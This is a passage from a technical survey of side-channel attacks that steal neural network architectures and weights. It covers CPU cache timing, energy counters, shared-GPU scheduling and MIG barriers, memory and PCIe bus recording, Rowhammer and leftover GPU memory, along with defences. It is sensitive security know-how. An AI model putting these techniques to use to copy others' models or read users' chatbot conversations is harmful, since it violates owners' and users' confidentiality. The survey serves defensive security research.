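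Operators can also restrict access to precise timers, or monitor the processor's event counters for the unusual number of cache misses an attack causes. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues describe several such systems, developed mainly to protect cryptographic and other general software. Coarse timers hinder any program that needs to measure short intervals, and some information may already have leaked by the time a detector acts.

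### Following calls to framework functions

An attacker can also look for whole layer operations. Frameworks such as TensorFlow have separate functions for convolution, pooling and activation, so the order in which a program calls them largely reveals the order of the layers. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepRecon, an attack that monitors these calls in the shared framework with Flush+Reload. It recovered the layer sequences of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 from a single inference each.

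Yan and colleagues point out that DeepRecon finds the number and types of layers but not the size of a filter or the number of neurons in a fully connected layer. Its developers overstate this result when they describe it as reconstructing the entire architecture. The attacker fills in the missing details by comparing the sequence of layers with published networks, as Liu, Zuzak and colleagues explain. This identifies a complete network only if that network is already public. A version of VGG-19 with twice as many filters would produce the same sequence of calls as the original.

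Two years later, much of the same team addressed this gap in *How to 0wn the NAS in Your Spare Time* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2020). They focused on designs found by neural architecture search, in which software tries out large numbers of architectures. Such a design may be expensive and unlike any published network. The researchers again used Flush+Reload on the framework's functions, but also measured roughly how long each operation took.

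A list of operations doesn't show how they connect, so the attack's algorithm generates every graph of connections that could have produced the list, then tries to find settings for each graph. Each operation's running time limits its possible filter counts and sizes, because larger operations take longer, and its output must have the right shape for the next operation. The algorithm discards graphs that can't satisfy these conditions.

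Hong and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, which detects malicious software, and ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier that an automated search had optimised for CPUs. The algorithm reconstructed both without errors, and without a list of candidates or any information about which family of networks each victim belonged to. Both designs were public, but that gave the algorithm no advantage. The more serious limitation is that a test on two networks gives little evidence of how often the method would fail on others.

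Both attacks depend on the victim and the attacker sharing one copy of the framework's code. The model's owner can prevent this by giving the model a private copy, which uses some extra memory. Against these attacks, this defence has much less overhead than partitioning the cache.

### Victims that share no code

Some attacks work even when the victim has a private copy of the library. Liu and Srivastava (2020) noted in *GANRED* that the earlier attacks relied on analysing library code shared by attacker and victim, and designed an attack that doesn't need shared code. Their attacker uses Prime+Probe to record the victim's overall cache activity without knowing which code causes it. The attacker then builds a network, records its cache activity in the same way, and adjusts its layers until the two recordings match. The match is measured by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average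 squared difference.

GANRED's name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that another can't distinguish from real data. Here the attacker's network takes the place of the first, and the error calculation replaces the second. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the original paper, report that GANRED recovered the exact structures of AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. GANRED also counts as reconstruction because it builds the architecture step by step rather than choosing from a list. However, all four networks are plain chains of layers, and three come from the same family, so these results don't show how well GANRED would work on networks with shortcut connections.

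According to the same survey, randomising GEMM doesn't defeat GANRED, because the attack compares total cache activity and not particular library functions. Isolating the cache would still defeat it. With GANRED, at least four cache attacks on CPUs had been published by the end of 2020. The FPGA papers of 2021 were therefore right that researchers had explored such attacks on CPUs, at least for recovering architectures.

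All four attacks assume that the victim runs its model through a framework or library. A deep learning compiler such as TVM or Glow instead turns a trained model into a standalone program, with code generated for each layer. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of the earlier attacks works on such programs, because there is no library to share with the victim or study in advance. It argues that GANRED also fails because the compiler may generate quite different code for the same layer in two different networks, so a partly correct copy of the victim's network may not produce a partly matching recording.

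However, the compiler's optimisations create a new leak. To use the cache efficiently, the compiler splits each layer's loops into blocks of a size chosen for that layer. This produces a short, repeating pattern of cache activity, and both the pattern and the number of repetitions depend on the layer's settings. DeepCache measures the two separately.

To recognise the pattern, Liu, Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to summarise each recording as a short list of numbers, with similar lists for noisy recordings of the same operation and different lists for different operations. To separate the repetitions, they trained a second network to compress recordings and restore them. It restores the common parts well but the rare moments between patterns badly, so its errors mark the boundaries. The attacker then looks up the closest match in a database of known operations.

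The database came from 30 image networks with 372 operations in total. The victims, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, ran on an Intel Core i7-9700K and were excluded from the training data. DeepCache can monitor either the first-level cache, which requires the attacker to run on the victim's own core, or the last-level cache, which all cores share. Using the last-level cache, it identified every operation and setting correctly in three of the four combinations of network and compiler. In the fourth, ResNet-18 compiled with TVM, it got 95.2% of the operation types and 92.6% of the settings right.

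The first-level cache gave worse results, even though it is usually the easier target. For programs compiled with Glow, DeepCache recovered only 71.9% of the settings of ResNet-18 and 87.5% of those of VGG-16. Liu, Yuan and colleagues traced most of the errors to inefficient code that read more data than the 32-kilobyte cache could hold. By the time the attacker finished one measurement, the victim had overwritten the entire cache, so every set looked equally busy. The same code couldn't fill the 12-megabyte last-level cache, so the patterns remained visible there.

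DeepCache reconstructs a network by matching its layers to entries in a database. The victim doesn't have to be a known network, but DeepCache will mislabel any layer with settings that no network in the database uses. Liu, Yuan and colleagues suggest that a person could often spot such errors, because the match is poor or the layer doesn't fit its neighbours. The attack doesn't directly recover the connections between layers, but matching input and output sizes reduced more than 10 million possible graphs to 16 for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18.

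Keeping the code private is therefore not enough to protect a compiled model. Cache partitioning applies to DeepCache as it does to the earlier attacks, but Liu, Yuan and colleagues note that such defences need changes to the system or the hardware, which customers can't easily make. It is therefore largely the cloud provider that decides whether to use them and bears the loss of performance.

### Reading the processor's energy counter

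The Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) feature on modern Intel and AMD processors keeps a running estimate of the energy they have used. Software uses RAPL to manage power, but an attacker can also read it at short intervals to get a power trace without an oscilloscope. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used RAPL to recover the architectures of neural networks running on Intel CPUs.

The counter gave Gao and colleagues only 1,000 readings a second. At a clock speed of 3 GHz, one reading covers 3 million cycles, whereas Yan and colleagues probed the cache every 2,000 cycles. The boundaries between layers, often visible in more detailed power traces, disappear at this rate. The best earlier attack on large networks used a magnetic probe beside a GPU and took at least 47,000 samples a second. When Gao and colleagues ran that attack's software on their own traces, it was much worse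 than their software at recovering the sequence of layers.

To solve this, they trained a neural network to label each reading with the type of layer running at that moment. The network combines a U-Net with a bidirectional LSTM. U-Net was developed to mark which parts of an image belong to which object, and here it marks stretches of the trace. The bidirectional LSTM processes a sequence forwards and backwards, so the readings before and after a point help to classify it. A run of readings with the same label is treated as one layer.

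Further classifiers then estimate most of each layer's settings from its part of the trace. The number of filters has too many possible values for a classifier to estimate well, so Gao and colleagues estimate how much computation the layer performed and calculate the number from that. In the earlier example, each filter needs 3136 × 576, or about 1.8 million, multiply-and-add steps. A layer estimated to perform about 116 million steps would therefore have 64 filters.

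Gao and colleagues trained the system on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures, all in widely used families, and tested it on 1,152 architectures outside the training set. The attack needed only one trace per victim. The recovered layer sequences were 99.75% accurate, based on the number of layer insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct them. The average F1 score for the settings was 99.60%; this score penalises both missed and false answers.

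This is reconstruction, and it was tested on a much larger set than any of the cache attacks. Even so, if an average of one layer in 400 is wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of attempts on a 152-layer network will contain at least one error in the sequence. The attacker also needs a large collection of training traces. The results are weaker evidence about designs that differ from the families in the training set.

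The main obstacle is access to the counter. After other researchers showed in 2020 that RAPL could leak secrets, Linux restricted it to privileged users, and anyone else who read it got only zeros. Gao and colleagues found that programs inside Docker containers, which many cloud services use to separate customers' software, could still read the real values in Docker 20.10.18. They reported this problem in July 2023. They could also read the counter from a virtual machine on one type of Amazon cloud server.

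Docker's developers released a fix that October, and Docker has since hidden the counter from containers by default. On an up-to-date Linux system with standard settings in 2026, neither an unprivileged program nor an ordinary Docker container should be able to carry out the published attack. An administrator can still expose the counter, for example to a monitoring tool, and cloud providers need to restrict access from virtual machines separately. Restricting the counter prevents ordinary programs from measuring their own energy use but doesn't slow the neural network, so its drawbacks are small compared with those of partitioning a cache.

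Restricting RAPL still leaves clock speed as a similar signal, because a processor changes its clock speed according to its power use. Gao and colleagues found that unprivileged programs on an ordinary Ubuntu server could read the current speed, also about 1,000 times a second. After training on these traces, their system recovered architectures about as accurately as it had from the energy counter. Hiding the clock speed as well would take another useful measurement away from ordinary software.

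Energy readings, unlike cache timings, can also reveal weights, because power use depends on the data a processor handles. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that used RAPL to find which ReLU neurons were active, and extracted all of a model's weights from those patterns. Coqueret and colleagues obtained the same information with an electromagnetic probe on a microcontroller. The victim ran inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor whose contents even the operating system can't read. Restricting the counter to administrators doesn't solve the problem there, because an enclave is supposed to keep secrets from administrators too.

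## Sharing a GPU with other programs

In the cache attacks on CPUs, the attacker's program usually ran on its own core and shared only a cache with the victim. Two programs on one GPU may share nearly everything or very little, depending on a setting the machine's operator chooses. Each published attack works under particular settings.

### How two programs share one GPU

By default, NVIDIA's GPUs use time slicing. Each program written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, runs in a context, which resembles a process on a CPU. Only one context can be active at a time, so a hardware scheduler gives each one a turn with the whole chip. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on three GPU models released between 2018 and 2022.

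Taking turns wastes capacity when a program is too small to fill the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) puts several CUDA programs into one context so that their GPU kernels can run at the same time. The kernels compete for the same caches, arithmetic units and memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, separates programs much more strictly. It divides a large data-centre GPU into as many as seven instances. According to Gu, Levine and colleagues in *Behind Bars*, each instance has its own streaming multiprocessors, its own part of the second-level cache and its own channels to memory.

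*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) describes signals that an ordinary program could use to spy on another. One is the amount of free GPU memory, which changes whenever the victim allocates or releases some. Another is the time the attacker's own work takes, which increases when the victim competes for the same hardware. A third comes from the GPU's performance counters, which count events such as cache misses and memory writes. A program can read the counters only for its own GPU kernels, but the attacker's count of cache misses rises when the victim pushes the attacker's data out of the cache.

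In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered Prime+Probe virtually impossible on a GPU, because any of thousands of threads might have caused a given cache miss. Performance counters looked like the better way to extract a neural network at the time. Later GPU cache attacks, cited by Kim and colleagues, proved the researchers wrong about Prime+Probe by recovering keystrokes and an encryption key.

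### One layer's size from performance counters

The victim in *Rendered Insecure* was a small training program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. It ran back-propagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. The attacker had only normal user permissions and shared the GPU with the victim through MPS.

The attacker's program launched several hundred GPU kernels in a row, with at least one block of threads on every multiprocessor. Different threads made heavy use of different caches, arithmetic units and memory, so that the victim would disturb at least some of those threads. The program read its counters after each kernel. The researchers varied the victim's input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and recorded 10 runs at each size. They trained a classifier that compared each new run with the three most similar recorded runs. Its F1 score was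 86.6% and its precision was 88.6%. The most informative counts included memory writes, second-level cache misses and stalled instructions.

UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020) describes this work as recovering secret machine learning models on cloud GPUs. That description is generous, because the reported experiment used a desktop graphics card, the GeForce GTX 745, and recovered only the size of the input layer. This is the number of values the network takes in, such as 784 for an image of 28×28 pixels, and anyone able to query the network usually knows it already. The classifier also chose among the sizes in its training data, and if those were the powers of two, there were only 11.

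The experiment did show that one program's counters can reveal something about another program's neural network. In response, NVIDIA issued a security bulletin and a driver patch, and it restricted the counters to privileged users.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues had proposed the milder remedy of keeping such measurements available but making them rarer or coarser. They tested it on a related attack that recognised websites from the amount of free GPU memory. Even when they severely limited queries, the attack's classifier had a precision of about 40%. Reporting free memory only in steps of 8 megabytes reduced the precision to about 7%. They expected the same approach to work for performance counters but did not test this.

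### Leaky DNN

FPGA papers usually cite Leaky DNN (Wei et al., 2020) as the attack on GPUs. It aimed to recover the whole sequence of layers and their settings, far more than the size of one layer. The victim was training a network while sharing the GPU with the attacker through time slicing, whereas most of the attacks on CPUs observe inference.

The signal comes from the slowdown caused by switching between programs. While the victim's program runs, its data replace some of the attacker's data in the caches. When the attacker's program runs again, it has to fetch that data from memory, which takes time and shows up in its counters. A convolution over a large image should displace more data than a simple activation function, so the slowdown depends on which layer was running.

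Mohammadi and colleagues write that the GPU saves and restores each program's state when it switches programs, and suggest that leftover register contents may leak information. But Gilman and Walls (2021), who studied deep learning jobs sharing a GPU, observed that registers and the multiprocessors' small working memory do not seem to move on and off the chip between turns. If the same was true of the GPU that Wei and colleagues used, the caches and main memory are the likelier source of the penalty.

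A layer can finish too quickly for the attacker to take many readings, so the attacker first slows the victim down by launching several lightweight GPU kernels at once. These kernels use turns on the GPU that would otherwise have gone to the victim. Each of the victim's layers then takes longer to run, and the attacker can take more readings of it. The readings come from CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for profiling programs.

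The attacker then has to turn a long series of noisy readings into a list of layers. Wei and colleagues used LSTMs, the kind of network that DeepTheft later applied to energy readings. One set of LSTMs labels each layer's type, and separate ones estimate its settings, including the number of neurons in a fully connected layer and the size, number and stride of a convolution's filters. The attacker has to train all of them in advance on networks whose layers are known.

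The last step corrects mistakes by applying common rules of network design. For example, pooling normally comes after a convolution, so if the labels are in the reverse order, one of them is probably wrong.

Training gives the attacker an advantage because the victim runs the same layers on every batch of examples. An attacker who misses part of a layer in one pass can observe it in the next, whereas a single inference allows only one short observation.

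Wei and colleagues tested the attack on a multilayer perceptron, which consists of fully connected layers, and on the image classifiers ZFNet and VGG-16. Mohammadi and colleagues report that it reconstructed well-known models such as ZFNet and VGG-16 with high precision. The attack reconstructs a model by decoding its layers one at a time, but it does not recover the weights.

Three networks are a small sample, and none of them has shortcut connections. The design rules help with a conventional network, but they could wrongly change an unusual design into a conventional one.

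The attack also had to get around NVIDIA's restriction on counters. According to Kim and colleagues, the attacker and the victim used separate virtual machines that shared one GPU, and Wei's group installed an older, unpatched driver on the attacker's machine. Cloud customers often administer their own virtual machines, so an attacker could plausibly do this, but only if the cloud shares a GPU between customers and lets them choose an old driver.

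### Totals from a profile

Leaky DNN needs a series of readings in the right order. A simpler kind of profile gives only totals, such as how many times each GPU kernel ran and its total running time. *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (O'Brien Weiss, 2023) used an attack called EZClone to show that such totals are enough to tell many networks apart. EZClone correctly predicted every architecture in PyTorch's collection of vision models. O'Brien Weiss also examined networks with some of their weights removed and GPUs with different resources.

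The 100% score is higher than any Leaky DNN achieved, but the task was easier because the attack only had to identify a network from PyTorch's fixed collection. The attack also relies on totals, which don't record the order of the layers, so two networks with the same layers in a different order could produce almost the same profile. O'Brien Weiss tested a defence that changes these totals with carefully placed dummy computation. It reduces the attack's success rate but adds work that is otherwise useless.

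Jha and colleagues chose an intermediate target in DeepPeep (2020), the design of the building blocks in compact networks. These networks, such as MobileNet, are small enough for phones and repeat a few kinds of block many times. Knowing the design of the blocks is more informative than knowing only which network on a list the victim matches, but the attack relies on the victim belonging to a family with a regular structure.

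### Timing a neighbour's turns

On a GPU with a current driver and default settings, an ordinary user can't read the performance counters, which blocks the attacks that depend on them. Kim and colleagues therefore built an attack that needs only a clock. It ran on fully patched systems with normal user permissions, and one of their test machines used a driver from April 2025.

Their attack takes advantage of the limit on the length of a turn. The attacker launches a GPU kernel that does nothing except count for 2.5 milliseconds. Because a turn ends after about 2.1 milliseconds, the scheduler has to interrupt this kernel, give the victim a turn, and then let the kernel finish its last 0.4 milliseconds. The attacker measures the time from start to finish, which is approximately

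measured time = 2.5 ms + victim's turn + 0.2 ms

where the last term is the overhead of the measurement. If the whole thing takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted 0.5 milliseconds. If it takes 4.5 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted 1.8. By repeating the measurement thousands of times, the attacker gets a record of how the victim used the GPU. The counting kernel hardly touches the caches or memory, so the method doesn't depend on competition for them.

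The researchers recorded 20 networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families while PyTorch trained them on photographs. They then used an LSTM to identify which of the 20 was running. Its average F1 score across three GPUs was 94.4%, while guessing would be right 5% of the time. It did almost as well when the victim trained on photographs that the attacker had never used.

Other programs running on the GPU make the attack harder. When the researchers added one to three copies of an unrelated program, the average score fell to 85.9% if the attacker had practised with the same number of copies. If the number was different, the average was 67.7%, and 50.2% in the worst case. A busy shared machine would be more like the case where the numbers differ, because its load keeps changing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attacker could check the current load with NVIDIA's standard monitoring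 tool and adapt, but they did not test this.

This attack, too, only identifies its target from a short list, so it recovers much less than Leaky DNN did. It matters because of the access it requires, which neither restricting the counters nor partitioning the cache takes away. NVIDIA could restrict the timing function or make it less precise, but the attacker might find another clock.

Always giving every program turns of equal length would deal with the cause, because the attacker would measure the same interval whatever the victim did. Kim and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's software for Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of programs on a cluster, can be set up to do this. MPS also stops this attack between CUDA programs, because they run side by side instead of taking turns, but *Rendered Insecure* exploited that arrangement.

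### A leak between hardware partitions

MIG may not be a complete defense, even though programs in different instances share neither time slices nor cache. Kim and colleagues recommend it against their attack. Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that a program in one instance can't push another instance's data out of the second-level cache, which rules out Prime+Probe. However, they also found another effect between instances that involves memory barriers.

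A memory barrier makes a GPU finish certain memory operations before it starts others. On the H100, barriers in one instance slightly delay memory reads in all the others. The delay is hard to distinguish from noise in ordinary reads, but one special type of read has much steadier timing. Barriers slowed these reads by about 0.7% on average, which was enough to detect the barriers reliably.

Neural network software rarely issues barriers directly, but on the H100 the GPU driver triggers one every time a program launches a GPU kernel. A single run of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, launched about 19,000 kernels. The attacker can track the timing of these launches from a different instance by measuring how long its own reads take. As described earlier, the launches follow the network's layers.

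Gu and colleagues recorded 20 language models, taking 300 traces of three seconds each and varying the prompts. Their classifier identified the correct model with an average F1 score of 94.3%. The same signal reveals some information about the length of prompts and answers. The attack doesn't require counters, special privileges or an old driver. Its main assumptions are that the victim handles a fixed number of requests at a time and that the attacker has been able to record the same models beforehand.

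Unexpectedly, the attack also worked on the newer H200 but failed on the older A100 and A30. On those older chips, barriers still cross from one instance to another, so two cooperating programs could use them as a covert channel to exchange messages. But launching a GPU kernel there doesn't trigger a barrier, so an ordinary neural network leaks little information. NVIDIA had presented the second generation of MIG, which began with the H100, as part of its protection for confidential workloads.

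Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference in the researchers' tests, which covered drivers up to July 2025. A victim could hide the signal by renting a second instance and running a program there that issues barriers at random. Adding barriers to the neural network's own code would also hide the signal, but would slow the network considerably.

### Who shares a GPU with a stranger

A more fundamental limitation is that these attacks require the attacker to share a GPU with the victim, and cloud providers commonly give a customer one or more whole GPUs. The models most worth stealing need at least one whole GPU. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, while the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory. The models they name in their detailed examples have roughly a billion weights. An attacker in a neighbouring partition is therefore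 more likely to find a small or medium-sized model than a leading one.

Sharing is still common enough for these attacks to matter. GPUs are expensive, and Gu and colleagues note that sharing is an established way for providers to keep them busy. Companies and universities also share GPUs among their own staff, for example through Kubernetes, and a colleague or someone using a compromised account can run the same attack as a stranger. Giving each user a whole GPU would close the channels inside the chip, but might leave much of its capacity unused.

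### Several GPUs in one server

A customer with a whole GPU may still share the server with other customers. Large servers contain several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections and communicate with the CPU over a PCIe bus. Side, Yao and Zhang showed in *LockedDown* that programs can detect each other through delays on the PCIe bus. MIG can't be relied on to prevent this, because it doesn't guarantee that PCIe traffic is isolated.

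*Spy in the GPU-box*, which Dutta and colleagues published in 2023, extended the cache attack so that a program on one GPU can spy on another. The program places data in the second GPU's memory and reads it over NVLink. Those reads pass through the second GPU's cache, so the attacker can use Prime+Probe on it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attack as inferring sensitive data, including information about a model, from a remote GPU. The attacker must be able to place data in the memory of the victim's GPU. An operator can prevent this by giving each customer exclusive use of a GPU's memory as well as its processor.

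Exclusive memory doesn't prevent leaks through the link between GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) presents covert and side-channel attacks that exploit this link. Two programs that send data over the same link delay each other, so the delays one program sees reflect how much data the other is moving. A neural network that spans several GPUs constantly moves intermediate results between them. The large models that are safest from another program on the same GPU may therefore be more exposed to these attacks, although traffic patterns give much less detail than the layer-by-layer readings in *Leaky DNN*.

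Whether another customer can reach the link depends on how the provider divides up its servers. In *CLOAKLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) treat another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network as a realistic threat. They mainly worry that such a GPU might directly read the victim's memory or intercept its traffic, which would expose the model's weights as well as its architecture.

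## Reading memory and bus traffic

A GPU exchanges data with its own memory chips and, over the PCIe link, with the CPU. An attacker who taps these connections may see only the addresses and amounts of data moving, or may read the data itself. Other attackers don't tap the connections but read data from memory that the system should have protected. Strictly, only attacks that use addresses and amounts are side-channel attacks, but all of these attacks matter for comparing chips because each depends on how the hardware moves and protects a model.

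### Recognising layers from memory traffic

*DeepSniffer*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020), describes an attack that reconstructs an image network's architecture without seeing any of the data. The attacker physically possesses one device, such as the computer in a partly self-driving car. They record the address of every read and write between the GPU and its memory, and the PCIe messages that mark the start and end of each GPU kernel. The attack works even if the device encrypts its data, because the addresses stay visible. Whatever the attacker learns also applies to every other device sold with the same model.

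The attacker uses the recording to calculate five numbers for each GPU kernel: its running time, the amount of data it read, the amount it wrote, the ratio of its input to its output, and its distance in the sequence from the earlier kernel whose results it uses. For example, a ReLU layer writes about as much as it reads, while a pooling layer writes less than it reads.

Hua and colleagues had already worked out architectures from the memory accesses of a specialised accelerator, but a GPU's memory traffic is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has seven ways of computing a convolution and chooses one while the program runs, so the same layer can appear as different kernels, and a single layer can involve more than ten. According to an earlier version of the work, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019),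 a typical network runs between 65 and 1,500 kernels. Caches also hide part of the traffic. When the researchers classified each kernel separately, they misclassified about 30% on average, and more than half in deeper networks.

They therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, where the surrounding sentence usually clarifies an ambiguous sound. An LSTM estimates how likely each kernel is to belong to each of seven layer types. A decoder then searches for the most probable sequence of layers, merging kernels that belong to the same layer. The system also learns which layers tend to follow one another, for instance that a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution.

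Hu and colleagues trained and checked the system on 8,500 randomly generated networks, so the victim doesn't have to belong to a known family. They then tested it on published designs, measuring the error rate as the number of corrections each predicted layer sequence needed, divided by the length of the true sequence. The rate was 1.7% for VGG-19, 4.0% for ResNet-34, 6.8% for ResNet-152 and 14.4% for NASNet-Large, which was designed by automated search. ResNet-152 has about 500 layers if normalisation and activation layers count separately, so 6.8% means about 35 mistakes.

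The method tolerates noise fairly well. On the random networks, the average error rate was 8% when the researchers altered the measured amounts by up to 5%, and 16% with changes of up to 30%. The method also accounts for how cuDNN runs a network, because the training networks ran on the same library. It may not work on networks built with a compiler such as TVM, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a possible defence but did not test.

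Inference only reads weights and input images, but it writes intermediate results and later reads them. An attacker can therefore tell that two layers are connected when one reads an address that the other wrote earlier. Shortcuts are easy to detect because the cache no longer holds the older result when the GPU needs it, so the GPU has to read it from memory. An attacker who can measure only the amount of traffic, for example with an antenna, can't trace connections this way and can reconstruct only simple chains of layers.

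Layer sizes are less certain. ReLU kernels read almost all of their input from memory rather than the cache, so the amount they read is close to the input's true size, and neighbouring layers must match it. In ResNet-18, a layer with 64 channels of 56×56 positions produces 200,704 values, and the attack estimated 200,968. However, 256 channels of 28×28 positions also give 200,704 values, as do 16 channels of 112×112. Hu and colleagues didn't try to resolve such cases and chose at random among the sizes that fitted.

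The researchers also used readings from the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40 GPU as a substitute for recording traffic on a real bus. They point to existing tools that record memory traffic, but an attacker using one would have to keep up with fast GPU memory and cope with gaps and unrelated traffic. The noise test covers only part of that problem.

### Whether the recovered architecture was useful

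Hu and colleagues then tested whether an imperfectly recovered architecture helps an attacker fool the victim network. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. It often fools other networks too, especially similar ones, so an attacker can develop it on substitutes and then use it on the victim.

The victim was ResNet-18. For each test, the researchers combined four substitute networks and altered 100 images from each of ten classes to make the substitutes give a particular wrong label. They then counted how often the victim gave the same label.

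| Architectures of the four substitutes | Success against the victim |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet, DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family, without ResNet-18 | 43% |
| Architectures recovered by the attack | 75.9% |

Similar architectures clearly helped, even though the recovered ones had some wrong sizes and a few wrong layers. But the researchers didn't include the public ResNet-18 design among the substitutes. An attacker who had only identified the victim could have used that design and might have done just as well, so the test doesn't show that reconstruction is better than identification when the victim is a public network. Reconstruction would matter more for a private design, which the researchers didn't test here.

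Oblivious RAM hides memory addresses so that an observer can't tell when a program returns to the same data, but Hu and colleagues say it can take up to ten times the memory bandwidth. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues describe methods with lower overhead, designed for neural networks, which shuffle each layer's data before use, add dummy accesses and randomise the layout of memory. Judging by the noise test, random extra traffic alone would do little against DeepSniffer. Hu and colleagues think false dependencies between layers might work better.

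### Recording the data on the PCIe link

An attacker who can read the data on the link doesn't have to infer anything from how much data crosses it. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considers companies that install their private models on customers' premises for a licence fee. The model's owner can protect the CPU's side with disk encryption and an enclave, and can keep other programs off the GPU. But ordinary GPUs of the time could not decrypt incoming data, so the weights had to travel from the CPU to the GPU unencrypted. A dishonest customer could record them by inserting a protocol analyser, an instrument for debugging PCIe devices.

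The hard part was interpreting the recording. Running a single image through a small digit classifier on a GeForce GT 730 produced more than a million packets, many of them out of order, and only about 2% were useful. NVIDIA doesn't document the command format, so Zhu and colleagues first ran known networks on the same types of GPU to learn what the commands looked like and which GPU kernel belonged to which layer.

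The command that launches a GPU kernel contains the addresses of the kernel's code, inputs and outputs. The attacker identifies the layer from the code, which also crossed the bus, and finds its connections by matching one kernel's output address to another's input address. Other values in the command give settings such as the stride. To recover a layer's weights, the attacker traces their address back to the transfer that brought them to the GPU and copies them from the recorded traffic.

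Zhu and colleagues rebuilt three networks, with about 270,000, 540,000 and 15 million weights, on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. Each attempt needed a recording of one inference and 5 to 17 minutes of analysis. On 10,000 test images, every copy had the same accuracy as its original. The attack copied the weights directly from the recording, so it counts as exact extraction, apart from details that matter only in training, such as the learning rate.

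Large models would be harder to record. The analyser could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, slightly too little for a version of VGG-16 that takes up about 500 megabytes, because the link also carries a lot of other data. Zhu and colleagues mention an analyser with 64 gigabytes of memory and suggest recording a large model in several parts. A 140-gigabyte language model would not fit in even the larger analyser at once. Jain and colleagues note that a language model server copies the weights to the GPU once, when the service starts. An attacker who begins recording later would miss them.

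### Data from memory the attacker can't open

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, call Hermes an "overt channel" that encrypting the link would close. Their own attack targets weights in a CPU's main memory, which the attacker has no permission to read. It uses Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in nearby rows until some bits flip. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. If the attacker controls the vulnerable bit and the victim's bits are above and below it, the attacker can infer the victim's bits by checking whether their own bit flipped.

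The attacker must be able to run an ordinary program on the victim's machine, know the network's architecture and have about 8% of the training data, but doesn't need to see the model's outputs. The main test used a ResNet-18 with 11 million 8-bit weights on an Intel CPU. In about ten days, the attack recovered the most significant bit of roughly 90% of the weights.

Knowing a weight's most significant bit reduces its possible values from 256 to 128, and each further bit halves the number again. Rakin and colleagues trained a substitute network whose weights had to stay within the ranges that the stolen bits allowed. The victim was 93.16% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A substitute trained with only the architecture and the attacker's data reached 72.68%, and adding the most significant bits raised this to 88.65%. Collecting the remaining bits took another week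 and raised accuracy only to 89.15%.

The stolen bits made a greater difference when the researchers used the substitute to create adversarial examples. Examples made with the architecture alone reduced the victim's accuracy to 62.58%, and those made with the most significant bits reduced it to 2.21%. The attack was less effective at producing an accurate copy. In Rakin and colleagues' comparison, MixMatch, a method for training with few labelled examples, did about two percentage points better without any stolen bits, although an attacker could combine the two. On a set of traffic signs, the substitute was 98.67% accurate without the bits.

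The attack also depends on the memory chips. The test machine used DDR3, an older type of memory, and 0.017% of its cells were vulnerable. Rakin and colleagues expected the method to work on DDR4 as well, since Rowhammer affects both.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear the small working memory of their processing units between GPU kernels. A program with ordinary permissions could therefore read what another program had left there, even if the two ran in separate containers. NVIDIA confirmed that its GPUs were not affected.

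On the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, this memory holds about 5 megabytes in total. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the original disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack on a chatbot running a language model with 7 billion weights. It estimates that an attacker could read about 80 megabytes of weights during one pass through the model. This is less than 2% of the model, so the attacker can't copy it this way, but can recognise a public model and then download its full set of weights.

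This lets the attacker read the chatbot's replies. The values entering the model's last layer take up only about 4 kilobytes, so the attacker can capture all of them and use the downloaded weights to calculate the next piece of text. The reconstructed replies had some missing, repeated or incorrect words but were easy to understand. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers had replaced one of the chatbot's routines with a more conventional version. The method identifies a public model and exposes a conversation, but it recovers only fragments of a private model.

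Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some of their devices by early 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that clears registers between programs and prevents programs from running in parallel on the GPU. This protection reduces the efficiency that makes sharing a GPU attractive.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

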